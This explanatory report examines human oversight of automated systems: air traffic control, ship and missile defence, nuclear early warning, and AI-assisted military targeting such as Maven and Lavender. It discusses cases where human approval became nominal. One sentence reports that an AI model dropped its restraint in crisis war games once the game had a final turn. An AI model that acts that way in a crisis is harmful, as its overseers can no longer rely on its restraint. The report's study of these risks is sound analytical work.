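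Experience may not help much either. A controller who steps in early never finds out whether it was necessary, and may wait a little longer each time until there is a close call. Dekker and Woods suggest that the machine should continuously show how much it is doing to keep things under control, so that the supervisor can follow a problem as it develops.

This was one session with six people who had never worked in such a system, so it can't show how often controllers would fail. But they had no time limit and could discuss every option. They would probably have found it harder alone and with only minutes to act.

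### Letting a computer keep aircraft apart

From 2001, Heinz Erzberger of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a different plan, in which a computer on the ground would keep aircraft apart. It would predict conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead, work out new routes for the aircraft involved, and send the routes straight to the cockpit by data link. A second, independent system would deal with conflicts only two or three minutes away, and TCAS would remain as the last resort. Controllers would handle unusual requests, emergencies and aircraft without the equipment. Erzberger hoped this would at least double the traffic a sector could handle.

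The plan avoids part of Dekker and Woods's dilemma, because an urgent conflict would pass to another machine rather than, as under free flight, to a controller who had not been following it. If an aircraft went silent, the computer would have the planned routes of all the others and could move twenty of them at once, a small task for a computer but a frantic one for a person.

If the computer failed with 32 aircraft in the sector from the workload table, twice its normal limit, the formula gives a load of about 220% for one team. Controllers could not take over, however well trained they were. Even if no more aircraft entered, the sector would take about 20 minutes to empty, so the machines would have to back each other up for at least that long. Erzberger's second system could provide this backup, but only if whatever stopped the first system left the second working.

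Controllers' organisations object to the direction as well as the details. IFATCA's *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), from the international federation of controllers' associations, rejects both removing people and turning them into monitors. It argues that complex systems will always produce surprises, and that people need active roles to deal with them. The Dekker and Woods experiment supports that argument for emergencies, but it is weaker evidence against automating routine conflicts, which take up so much of a busy controller's time.

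### SMART and the traffic managers

The FAA's newest tool leaves the job of keeping aircraft apart to people. On 21 September 2026, the FAA launched *SMART* (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an $875 million system, starting with the three major airports around Washington. According to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), it considers all planned airline flights along with the weather and suggests changes that would reduce congestion. Traffic managers, who work hours ahead, use the system.

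Supporters expect the software to prevent problems before they reach a controller. Ryan (2026) reports in *Duffy* that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised fewer delays and less stress for controllers, and said that AI would supply information but not make the decisions. The airlines' trade association also welcomed the software. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built it, stresses that a traffic manager decides whether to accept each recommendation.

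Don Beyer, who represents the area around Reagan National in Congress, objected that the FAA was using his constituents as "guinea pigs". A conversation with the head of the FAA later eased some of his worries, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). Dave Riley, a former controller, called SMART a step in the right direction but doubted it would do much about the shortage of thousands of controllers. The controllers' union said it had played no part in designing, testing or introducing the system, so it could not judge the effect on their work.

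Traffic managers have far more time than a pilot with a resolution advisory, so they could properly review a recommendation before approving it. They may still find it hard to check one that draws on more than 200 sources of data. Controllers will have fewer peaks to deal with if the FAA uses SMART to spread the same flights more evenly, but they may end up as busy as before if airlines fill the gaps with more flights, as their hopes for extra capacity suggest they will.

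### Stopping the traffic

As SMART launched, the FAA was also using a much older method of limiting the load, pausing flights. A circuit had failed at an FAA facility in Philadelphia, and a construction crew had already cut the backup line by accident, so the FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at two of New York's main airports. In mid-November 2026, a network fault at the FAA led to the longest nationwide grounding in 25 years, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

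Grounding flights is expensive, but it lets the FAA trade a safety problem for a delay. Controllers still have to separate and land the aircraft already in the air, perhaps with less equipment than usual, but their workload falls with each landing because no new flights take off.

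## Missile defence and nuclear warning: deciding within minutes

Nobody can pause an incoming missile the way the FAA can pause flights when controllers have too much to do. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to respond, and a president facing a nuclear attack may have a few minutes. Navies have let machines fire at missiles automatically since about 1980, while the United States and China say that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. A mistaken nuclear launch would do far more harm than a mistake in a ship's missile defence.

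### A missile at the horizon

A sea-skimming missile flies just above the waves, so the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. In *Integrated Ship Defense*, Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001) describe one that appears 10 nautical miles away and flies at half a nautical mile a second, which leaves the ship 20 seconds before impact. They estimate that a person typically takes 15 seconds to decide. The table compares this missile with a slower one flying at 1,100 km/h, roughly the speed given for a Houthi cruise missile in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024). The table's times for the radar and the ship's own missile are assumptions.

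| Step | Length | Fast missile: time left | Slower missile: time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crosses the horizon | – | 20 s | 61 s |
| Radar confirms the track | 4 s | 16 s | 57 s |
| Crew decides | 15 s | 1 s | 42 s |
| Ship's missile reaches it | 8 s | Too late | 34 s |

If a machine decides in one second, the ship's missile meets the fast missile about 3.5 nautical miles from the ship, with seven seconds to spare. A machine can also speed up the radar step a little by passing a doubtful track to a radar that updates faster. But it cannot extend the ship's radar beyond the horizon or make the ship's missile fly faster. To gain more time, the ship needs a report from a radar elsewhere, such as on another ship or an aircraft.

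More time also allows more shots. Suppose two missiles are coming and each shot has an 80% chance of stopping its target. With one shot at each missile, the ship has a 64% chance of stopping both (0.8 × 0.8). With three shots at each, it has a 99.2% chance of stopping any one missile and a 98.4% chance of stopping both. So a crew that takes 15 seconds to decide may lose the second and third shots even if it is in time for the first.

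### Letting the ship fire by itself

Aegis, the combat system aboard Vincennes, lets the crew choose how much to automate. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings. In the manual setting, a person directs each engagement. Two intermediate settings automate more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the system fires. In the fourth, the system fires at whatever meets preset conditions unless a person stops it.

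Phalanx is a radar-guided gun for stopping threats in the last mile or two before they reach a ship. The U.S. Navy, which first installed it in 1980, says it can search, track, fire and check the result by itself. In January 2024, a Phalanx aboard USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile about a mile from the ship, as Lendon reported in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*. At 1,100 km/h, the missile was about five seconds away.

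Automatic fire is another form of pre-authorisation. On the ships that Prengaman and colleagues describe, officers write rules for each sector around the ship. One sample rule lets the ship automatically launch two missiles at an unidentified aircraft or missile flying at 500 knots or more. This rule would not have triggered an automatic launch at Iran Air Flight 655, which never exceeded about 385 knots, but it would not protect a fast friendly jet.

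The system also requires stronger evidence for actions that would do more harm if they were wrong. Its designers accept one false alert to the crew a day, one mistaken decoy launch every *x* hours, one mistaken firing of the gun every 10*x* hours, and one mistaken missile launch every 100*x* hours. The value of *x* is secret, but if it were 100, the system could launch a missile by mistake about once every 14 months of automatic operation. In a dangerous situation, officers can choose a more sensitive setting and accept more mistakes.

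Armed forces have accepted this arrangement for decades because the targets are usually missiles with nobody aboard, and a mistake often wastes only ammunition. The crew can also limit automatic fire to a short period and one direction. Leaving it off can be deadly too, as in 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* (Whitely, 2001) cites that attack as a reason for building faster automatic defences.

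According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), US policy requires a special review by senior officials for most autonomous weapons, but exempts supervised ones that defend crewed bases and ships against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack sends more missiles at once than people could handle one by one.

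Narrow rules still allow some mistakes. In February 1991 a Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett treated a cloud of metal strips as a target and fired at it. The battleship Missouri had released the strips as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each engagement, and an automatic one, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, worked on Patriot for the Army over more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but came to rely on it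 after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what went wrong:

- Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, and the investigators thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have.
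- The jet's automatic identification equipment did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without warning the crew.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had only a relayed radio link to headquarters and a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

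The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules and launched the missile in what they believed was self-defence. The investigators found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to the official finding, summarised in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

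Hawley describes the order differently. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley adds that there was no Iraqi missile. Interference had created a false track, and the Patriot missile's seeker found the jet while searching for a target.

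The two accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's is partly a personal recollection, but he studied the shootings for the Army and drew on its classified inquiries. On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because whatever misled one could also have misled the other.

### Whether the crews could have judged

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

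Even a very low error rate causes deaths when so many friendly aircraft are flying. The two losses amount to about one for every 20,000 missions, but American Patriot units opened fire only 11 times, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. An operator who saw a hostile symbol therefore had good reason to doubt it. According to the board, however, the operating method was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

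Hawley's earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), found that tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but that crew training had not included this. Crews practised fixed drills instead of learning to question what they saw. The Army's own inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

The Patriot crew's approval of the shot at the Tornado was close to a formality. They had the authority to hold fire and a minute to decide, but nearly all their information came from the machine they were supposed to check. Holding fire would also have put their lives at risk if the machine's classification was correct. The crew were still exercising judgement, since a reply from the jet's identification equipment would have stopped the engagement, but they were following a rule that worked badly when that equipment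 failed.

Still, a person could have made a difference. In the first shooting, someone trained on false alarms might have known that a descending aircraft near a friendly airbase could look like a missile, and waited a few seconds. In the second shooting, if Hawley is right, a person had time to think but did not realise that an order to get ready was also an order to fire.

The Air Force's immediate remedy went to the other extreme, barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, but it also recommended fixing the identification equipment, which had done badly in exercises for years. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

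Two decades later, poor identification contributed to another such accident. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the identification system and the data link between ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks, and the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. More human control would not have helped much, because the crew was relying on the same bad information.

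### A nuclear attack in thirty minutes

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, while one fired from a submarine near the coast might take 12. The table uses rounded assumptions to show what would have to happen for the United States to launch its own land-based missiles before the attack arrived.

| Step | Assumed length | Land-based missile: time left | Submarine missile: time left |
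|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 min | 29 min | 11 min |
| Officers assess the warning | 3 min | 26 min | 8 min |
| A conference call reaches and briefs the president | 5 min | 21 min | 3 min |
| The president decides | 6 min | 15 min | Too late |
| Crews receive the order and launch | 5 min | 10 min | Too late |

The six minutes for the president's decision come from Ronald Reagan's memoirs, in which he asked how anyone could apply reason in that time. In the submarine case, even a president who decided instantly would be two minutes late.

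Software could shorten several of these steps by comparing the satellite data with known launches in seconds, connecting the conference call and sending the order. If it made the officers' assessment instantaneous, the president would have one minute in the submarine case. Completing these steps sooner would not help anyone understand a nuclear attack faster.

Some of the evidence also takes time to arrive. Satellites detect the rockets' heat soon after launch, but ground radars cannot confirm a long-range attack until the warheads rise above the radars' horizon, perhaps ten minutes or more later. The ten spare minutes in the land-based case are valuable because they let the president wait for this second, independent source.

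The six-minute deadline applies only if the president wants to launch the land-based missiles before an attack could destroy them. These missiles are vulnerable because they sit in silos at known locations. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command plane, though he was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. Somebody had fed a test scenario into the live warning system, causing an alert that lasted about six minutes.

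In the early hours of 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, displays at different command posts didn't match, and NORAD's own sensors showed nothing. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty computer chip that cost 46 cents. The system constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip had put twos in place of some of the zeros.

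Official investigations documented both incidents, but a more dramatic story depends on memory. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in 1996 that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him about receiving a telephone call at three in the morning reporting 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to wake the president when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The time of the calls fits the June 1980 incident better than the one in November 1979, which happened during the working day.

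People caught these errors by comparing the warning with a separate source. This is a good argument for independent sensors but a weaker one for human judgement, because software could have made the same comparison. A simple automatic check of outgoing messages against NORAD's own data would probably have stopped the 1980 alarm before it reached any bomber crew.

### Stanislav Petrov

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

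Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed anything. He also described a gut feeling and said he had been only about half sure.

Yuri Votintsev, the retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the false alarm public in the 1990s, which is good evidence that it happened. The account of what Petrov thought, and in what order, comes almost entirely from interviews he gave years later. He said his superiors reprimanded him for leaving the duty log blank, and that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

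Petrov's part in preventing a war is also uncertain. His job was to report the warning, and only the leadership could order a launch. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no launch decision could have depended on a single source of information. The Russian government had an interest in making its system sound safe, but ground radars were a second source, and a few minutes later they would have shown no missiles. Petrov's report mattered because leaders who were already frightened did not have to spend those minutes thinking an attack might be under way. We cannot know what they would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

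### Whether a machine should order retaliation

Supporters of automation worry most about an attack that kills the leaders first. An enemy might be more tempted to strike if it believed it could destroy Washington before anyone ordered retaliation. In "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster missiles were leaving the president too little time, and that the United States should consider an automated response based on decisions made beforehand.

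David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) takes its title from Perimeter, a Soviet system that entered service in 1985. According to Hoffman, Soviet designers considered making it fully automatic but put a few officers in a deep bunker instead. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis. If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, the officers could launch rockets that broadcast the order to fire. The leaders would thus authorise the officers in advance, and the officers would respond to explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a launch warning.

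Acting on a launch warning is far more dangerous because real attacks are rare. Suppose a system gives one serious false alarm a year, never misses a real attack, and the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. For an alarm to be more likely true than false, false alarms would have to occur less often than once in a thousand years. To show that from experience with 95% confidence, engineers would have to run the system for about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

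Patriot's designers could learn from real engagements, and navies can test a ship's gun against target drones. Nuclear war can only be simulated, and the simulations include only the faults that engineers have thought of. The 1979 alarm shows that engineers can also miss a fault in how they use the simulation itself.

Like machines, officers have no real nuclear attacks to learn from, but an officer who doubts what the screen shows can delay answering and look for other evidence. Programmers can tell a machine to wait too, and modern AI can draw on general knowledge much as Petrov did. But AI may still behave differently under conditions nobody tested. In Payne's crisis games, one model's restraint disappeared when the game had a final turn.

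Hesitation is valuable in responding to a nuclear warning because launching on a false alarm is a much worse mistake than responding late to a real attack. A ship that waits ten seconds too long to fire at an incoming missile may sink. A country with submarines at sea that waits ten minutes too long may lose its silos and perhaps its leaders, which would be a catastrophe, but it can still retaliate. If it launches on a false alarm, it starts the war itself. The danger to its leaders is a good reason to protect communications and decide who takes over, but a poor reason to let a machine act on a warning.

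### Human control and Golden Dome

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no inspections and did not define control, and it does not legally bind Biden's successors. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

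The statement also covers only the final decision. A president who had six minutes and saw only a machine's assessment would satisfy its wording, even if the approval was nominal. To make human control more meaningful, governments would have to protect the earlier steps too, for instance by letting officers see the raw sensor data and keeping satellite and radar warnings separate.

Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, would include interceptors in space that can hit missiles while their engines are still burning. In an illustrative case, the engines burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to establish a track, and an interceptor needs 120 seconds to arrive. That leaves 15 seconds for the decision, which is about as long as a ship's officer takes to decide and far too short for a conference call.

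The order does not specify who or what would decide to fire, and official statements about military AI in general allow for either a person or a machine. Revised targeting doctrine from April 2026 states that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements could be true of Golden Dome if officials do not count each interceptor launch as a critical decision.

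The exception for defending ships and bases may not cover interceptors in orbit, because an earlier Department of Defense directive limited it to local defence and these interceptors would defend a whole continent. A mistake could also be more serious. Rockets carrying satellites look much like missiles in their first minutes, and if an American interceptor destroyed a Russian or Chinese one, that country's government might see it as the start of an attack.

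An officer with 15 seconds to approve each shot could do little more than confirm that somebody had switched the system on, but people could still make the important decision in advance. They could allow automatic fire only during a crisis, only against launches from certain places, or only when several missiles rise at once, much as ships' officers limit automatic fire by the target's speed and direction. Each limit would prevent some mistakes but let some real attacks through.

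## Choosing military targets at high volume

Officers choosing targets for strikes usually have more time than a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, because a target such as an ammunition store will still be there tomorrow. Some targets are more urgent, such as a mobile missile launcher or a general at a meeting, but much of the pressure comes from the number of targets that the officers' own software proposes. The main problem is therefore the rate of decisions rather than their deadlines, and the striking side largely sets that rate.

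Waiting is also less dangerous here than in missile defence. An officer who holds back a doubtful strike may lose an opportunity, and in a hard-fought war that can lead to deaths later, but there is often time to check the target again.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, including which people to attack and how much civilian harm an attack can justify. Weighing that harm is difficult and needs judgement, because no rule fixes in advance how many bystanders' deaths would be justified to destroy an ammunition store.

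### From sensor data to a strike

A *decision-support system* gathers information and proposes options, but leaves the decision to people. The best-known military example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI into military operations. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, traces how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises. A target passes through roughly these steps:

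1. **Combining data.** The system brings together satellite images, drone video, radar and written reports, and shows them on one map with the positions of friendly forces.
2. **Detection.** Image-recognition software highlights objects that may be worth attacking, such as vehicles. Analysts work out what each object is and whether it is a lawful target.
3. **Ranking.** Staff put the targets in order of importance, with the software's help.
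4. **Matching.** The staff assign each target to a unit with a suitable weapon. Software of this kind can suggest which unit is best placed to fire.
5. **Approval.** The request goes up the chain of command, and an officer accepts or refuses it. The unit then receives the order.
6. **Damage assessment.** Analysts examine the result of the strike and store their findings in the system.

Detecting an object is much easier than knowing what it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his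 claim and never released the results of a second review. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not show whether the people inside were fighters.

Mistakes in the early steps are hard to see at the approval step. If an old map wrongly labels a building as a barracks, the software may rank the building and suggest a weapon on that basis. The officer then sees a complete and consistent proposal that rests entirely on one wrong label. Patriot crews faced a similar problem when several batteries confirmed a track that did not exist.

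### A thousand decisions an hour

Discussions of Maven repeatedly cite three figures from the 18th Airborne Corps, none of which measures how good the decisions were.

Probasco's paper is an early public source for two of the figures. Army leaders hoped to use Maven to help units make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour on the battlefield. This goal included decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one.

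Probasco also reported that about 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the comparison, but Probasco worked on both studies, so this is not independent confirmation. The 20 people were working in exercises, where the enemy does not hide among real civilians and mistakes kill nobody. The comparison is good evidence that the software saves a great deal of staff work, but it doesn't show that the smaller team chose targets equally well.

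The third figure comes from Katrina Manson, who reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that a targeting officer in the corps could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. The figure is one officer's estimate of the most he could do, and nobody has published records of how long reviews take in practice.

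If 1,000 proposals arrive each hour, the number of reviewers needed depends almost entirely on how long each review takes. In the table, reviewers are busy at most 70% of the time, the limit that earlier research on supervisors suggests.

| Time for each decision | Reviewers needed for 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 8 |
| 45 seconds | 18 |
| 2 minutes | 48 |
| 10 minutes | 239 |
| 30 minutes | 715 |

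A team of 20 could therefore reach the Army's goal at 45 seconds a decision, if nearly all of them did nothing but review proposals. At ten minutes a decision, the Army would need more than 200 reviewers and would lose much of its saving in staff. The Army could also let software dismiss obviously unsuitable proposals, but then nobody would check those dismissals.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

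The shortest reported target reviews come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's official page for a congressional hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes the article in the hearing record.

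According to the officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It compared each person with known members, using signs such as changing phones often. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The number depended on where the army set the threshold, so commanders could get more targets by lowering it. One officer recalled constant pressure from superiors to "bring us more targets".

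Early in the war, the army checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found that about 90% of them belonged to an armed group. After that, the officers said, the army let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

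An officer working at that speed could check 180 names in an hour. If 10% were wrong, 18 of those people would not have belonged to an armed group. On this account, the officer's approval was nominal, because checking that the target was male would catch an error only when the person was a woman. It would not reveal that a man Lavender had marked did not belong to an armed group.

The Israeli army denied this account, saying it does not use AI to identify or predict who is a militant. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

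Part of the disagreement is about words, since a database that combines signs into a score could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about the checks is more substantial. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show that staff followed it. The officers spoke anonymously, and the 20-second estimate came from one of them, so it may not be typical. The army could largely settle the matter with its own logs, if they record how long each file was open and what the analyst looked at, but it has not published them.

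### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war with Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month.

That was an average of about 42 targets an hour on the first day, or one every 86 seconds. The reviews may have been slower than the strikes, because planners probably prepared many of the targets before the war, as armed forces usually do for an opening attack. Even without preparation, about 180 reviewers working eight-hour shifts could have given each target an hour's review while staying within the 70% limit. So a high number of strikes doesn't prove that the checking was hurried, but checking every target thoroughly would have taken a lot of people.

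After the first day, the average fell to about 17 an hour. Sources quoted by Axios said the campaign's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command, had told Washington by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. That suggests the early pace was at least partly a choice. Commanders had good military reasons to hit air defences and missile launchers quickly, but those reasons did not apply equally to every building on the list.

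### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, and independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Some early reports gave higher totals.

There is strong evidence that an American missile hit the school. The weapon was a Tomahawk, and only the United States was firing Tomahawks in that war. In May, Cooper said the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The United States has still not accepted responsibility.

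*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. A wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard of proof is lower than the one required for a criminal conviction. According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission concluded that US forces had relied on insufficiently verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to confirm that the building was still a military target. The mission found no sign that anyone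 was using the school for military purposes.

Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the UN mission considered the school the intended point of impact because the strikes hit it more than once. This implies that someone aimed at the building, but not that they knew it was full of children. The mission accused US forces of recklessness, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and went ahead. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school intentionally. The US government did not reply to the mission's letters, so the mission's report lacks the American account of the decision.

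The claim that old data caused the mistake comes mainly from the press. Common Dreams quotes a New York Times report that the military made a targeting error while attacking the neighbouring base, which had once included the school building. The satellite images make this plausible, and it fits the mission's finding about the failure to update intelligence. This claim and the report about a commander could both be true if someone placed him at the base and an old map still showed the school as part of it.

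The evidence about Maven's part is much weaker. Central Command has confirmed it used AI tools in the campaign, and O'Connor mentions press reports that blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. In Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, three Democratic senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform used outdated map data at Minab, but their letter offers no independent proof. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting but that she needed to know for certain, according to Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*.

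The public doesn't know whether Maven proposed the building as a target, who approved the strike, how long they spent on it or what they saw. The Pentagon's inquiry could answer these questions, but the Pentagon had not published it by late November.

If old data were to blame, more time would have helped only if the reviewer had used it to look at new evidence, such as a recent photograph that might have shown the wall and the school. Rereading a file that listed the building as part of a naval base would not have revealed the error. The wall had been there for about ten years, so there was no need to make this check in a hurry. A tip about a commander could explain a rushed decision to fire, but not why the record of the building was still wrong that morning.

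### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall. Shabibi looked for a wider pattern in an investigation also published by The Intercept as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). According to Manson's book on Project Maven, the US military introduced the software to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures.

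| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average per strike accounts for the other 19.

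The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the first period had only 64 strikes, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The figures are much better evidence that the United States struck more often than that each strike became more dangerous.

They are even weaker evidence that Maven was responsible. Shortly before the software arrived, the Trump administration had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". It loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. These changes could explain the additional strikes and deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes that used Maven with others under the same rules.

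The counts of the dead are uncertain too. Airwars records a minimum and a maximum because its sources often disagree. Official figures are far lower. In February 2020, The Intercept (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilian deaths in Somalia since 2007, while the US military had admitted two. The new study's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so Airwars has evidently added deaths to its records since then.

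Shabibi's more cautious conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is better supported. Palantir says its technology helps protect civilians. That may be true of the current system, which is much newer than the one used in Somalia, but the company gave no figures in its statement to support the claim.

### Whether people are still deciding

Commanders say that people remain in charge. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Cooper wrote in March 2026, in a statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

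Much of the work of targeting is copying coordinates, finding photographs and filling in forms, which doesn't need an officer's judgement. If software does this work instantly, the officer has more time to consider whether the strike is right. This is compatible with the estimates of 30 approvals an hour without Maven and 80 with it, which allow 120 and 45 seconds per target. Suppose that finding files took 90 of the original 120 seconds, leaving 30 for thinking. If Maven finds the files instantly, the officer has all 45 seconds to think.

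But an armed force can use the saved time to think harder about each target or to approve more targets, and the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests it will approve more. Cooper's statement also shows only who gives final approval. It could be true even if officers approved everything the software proposed.

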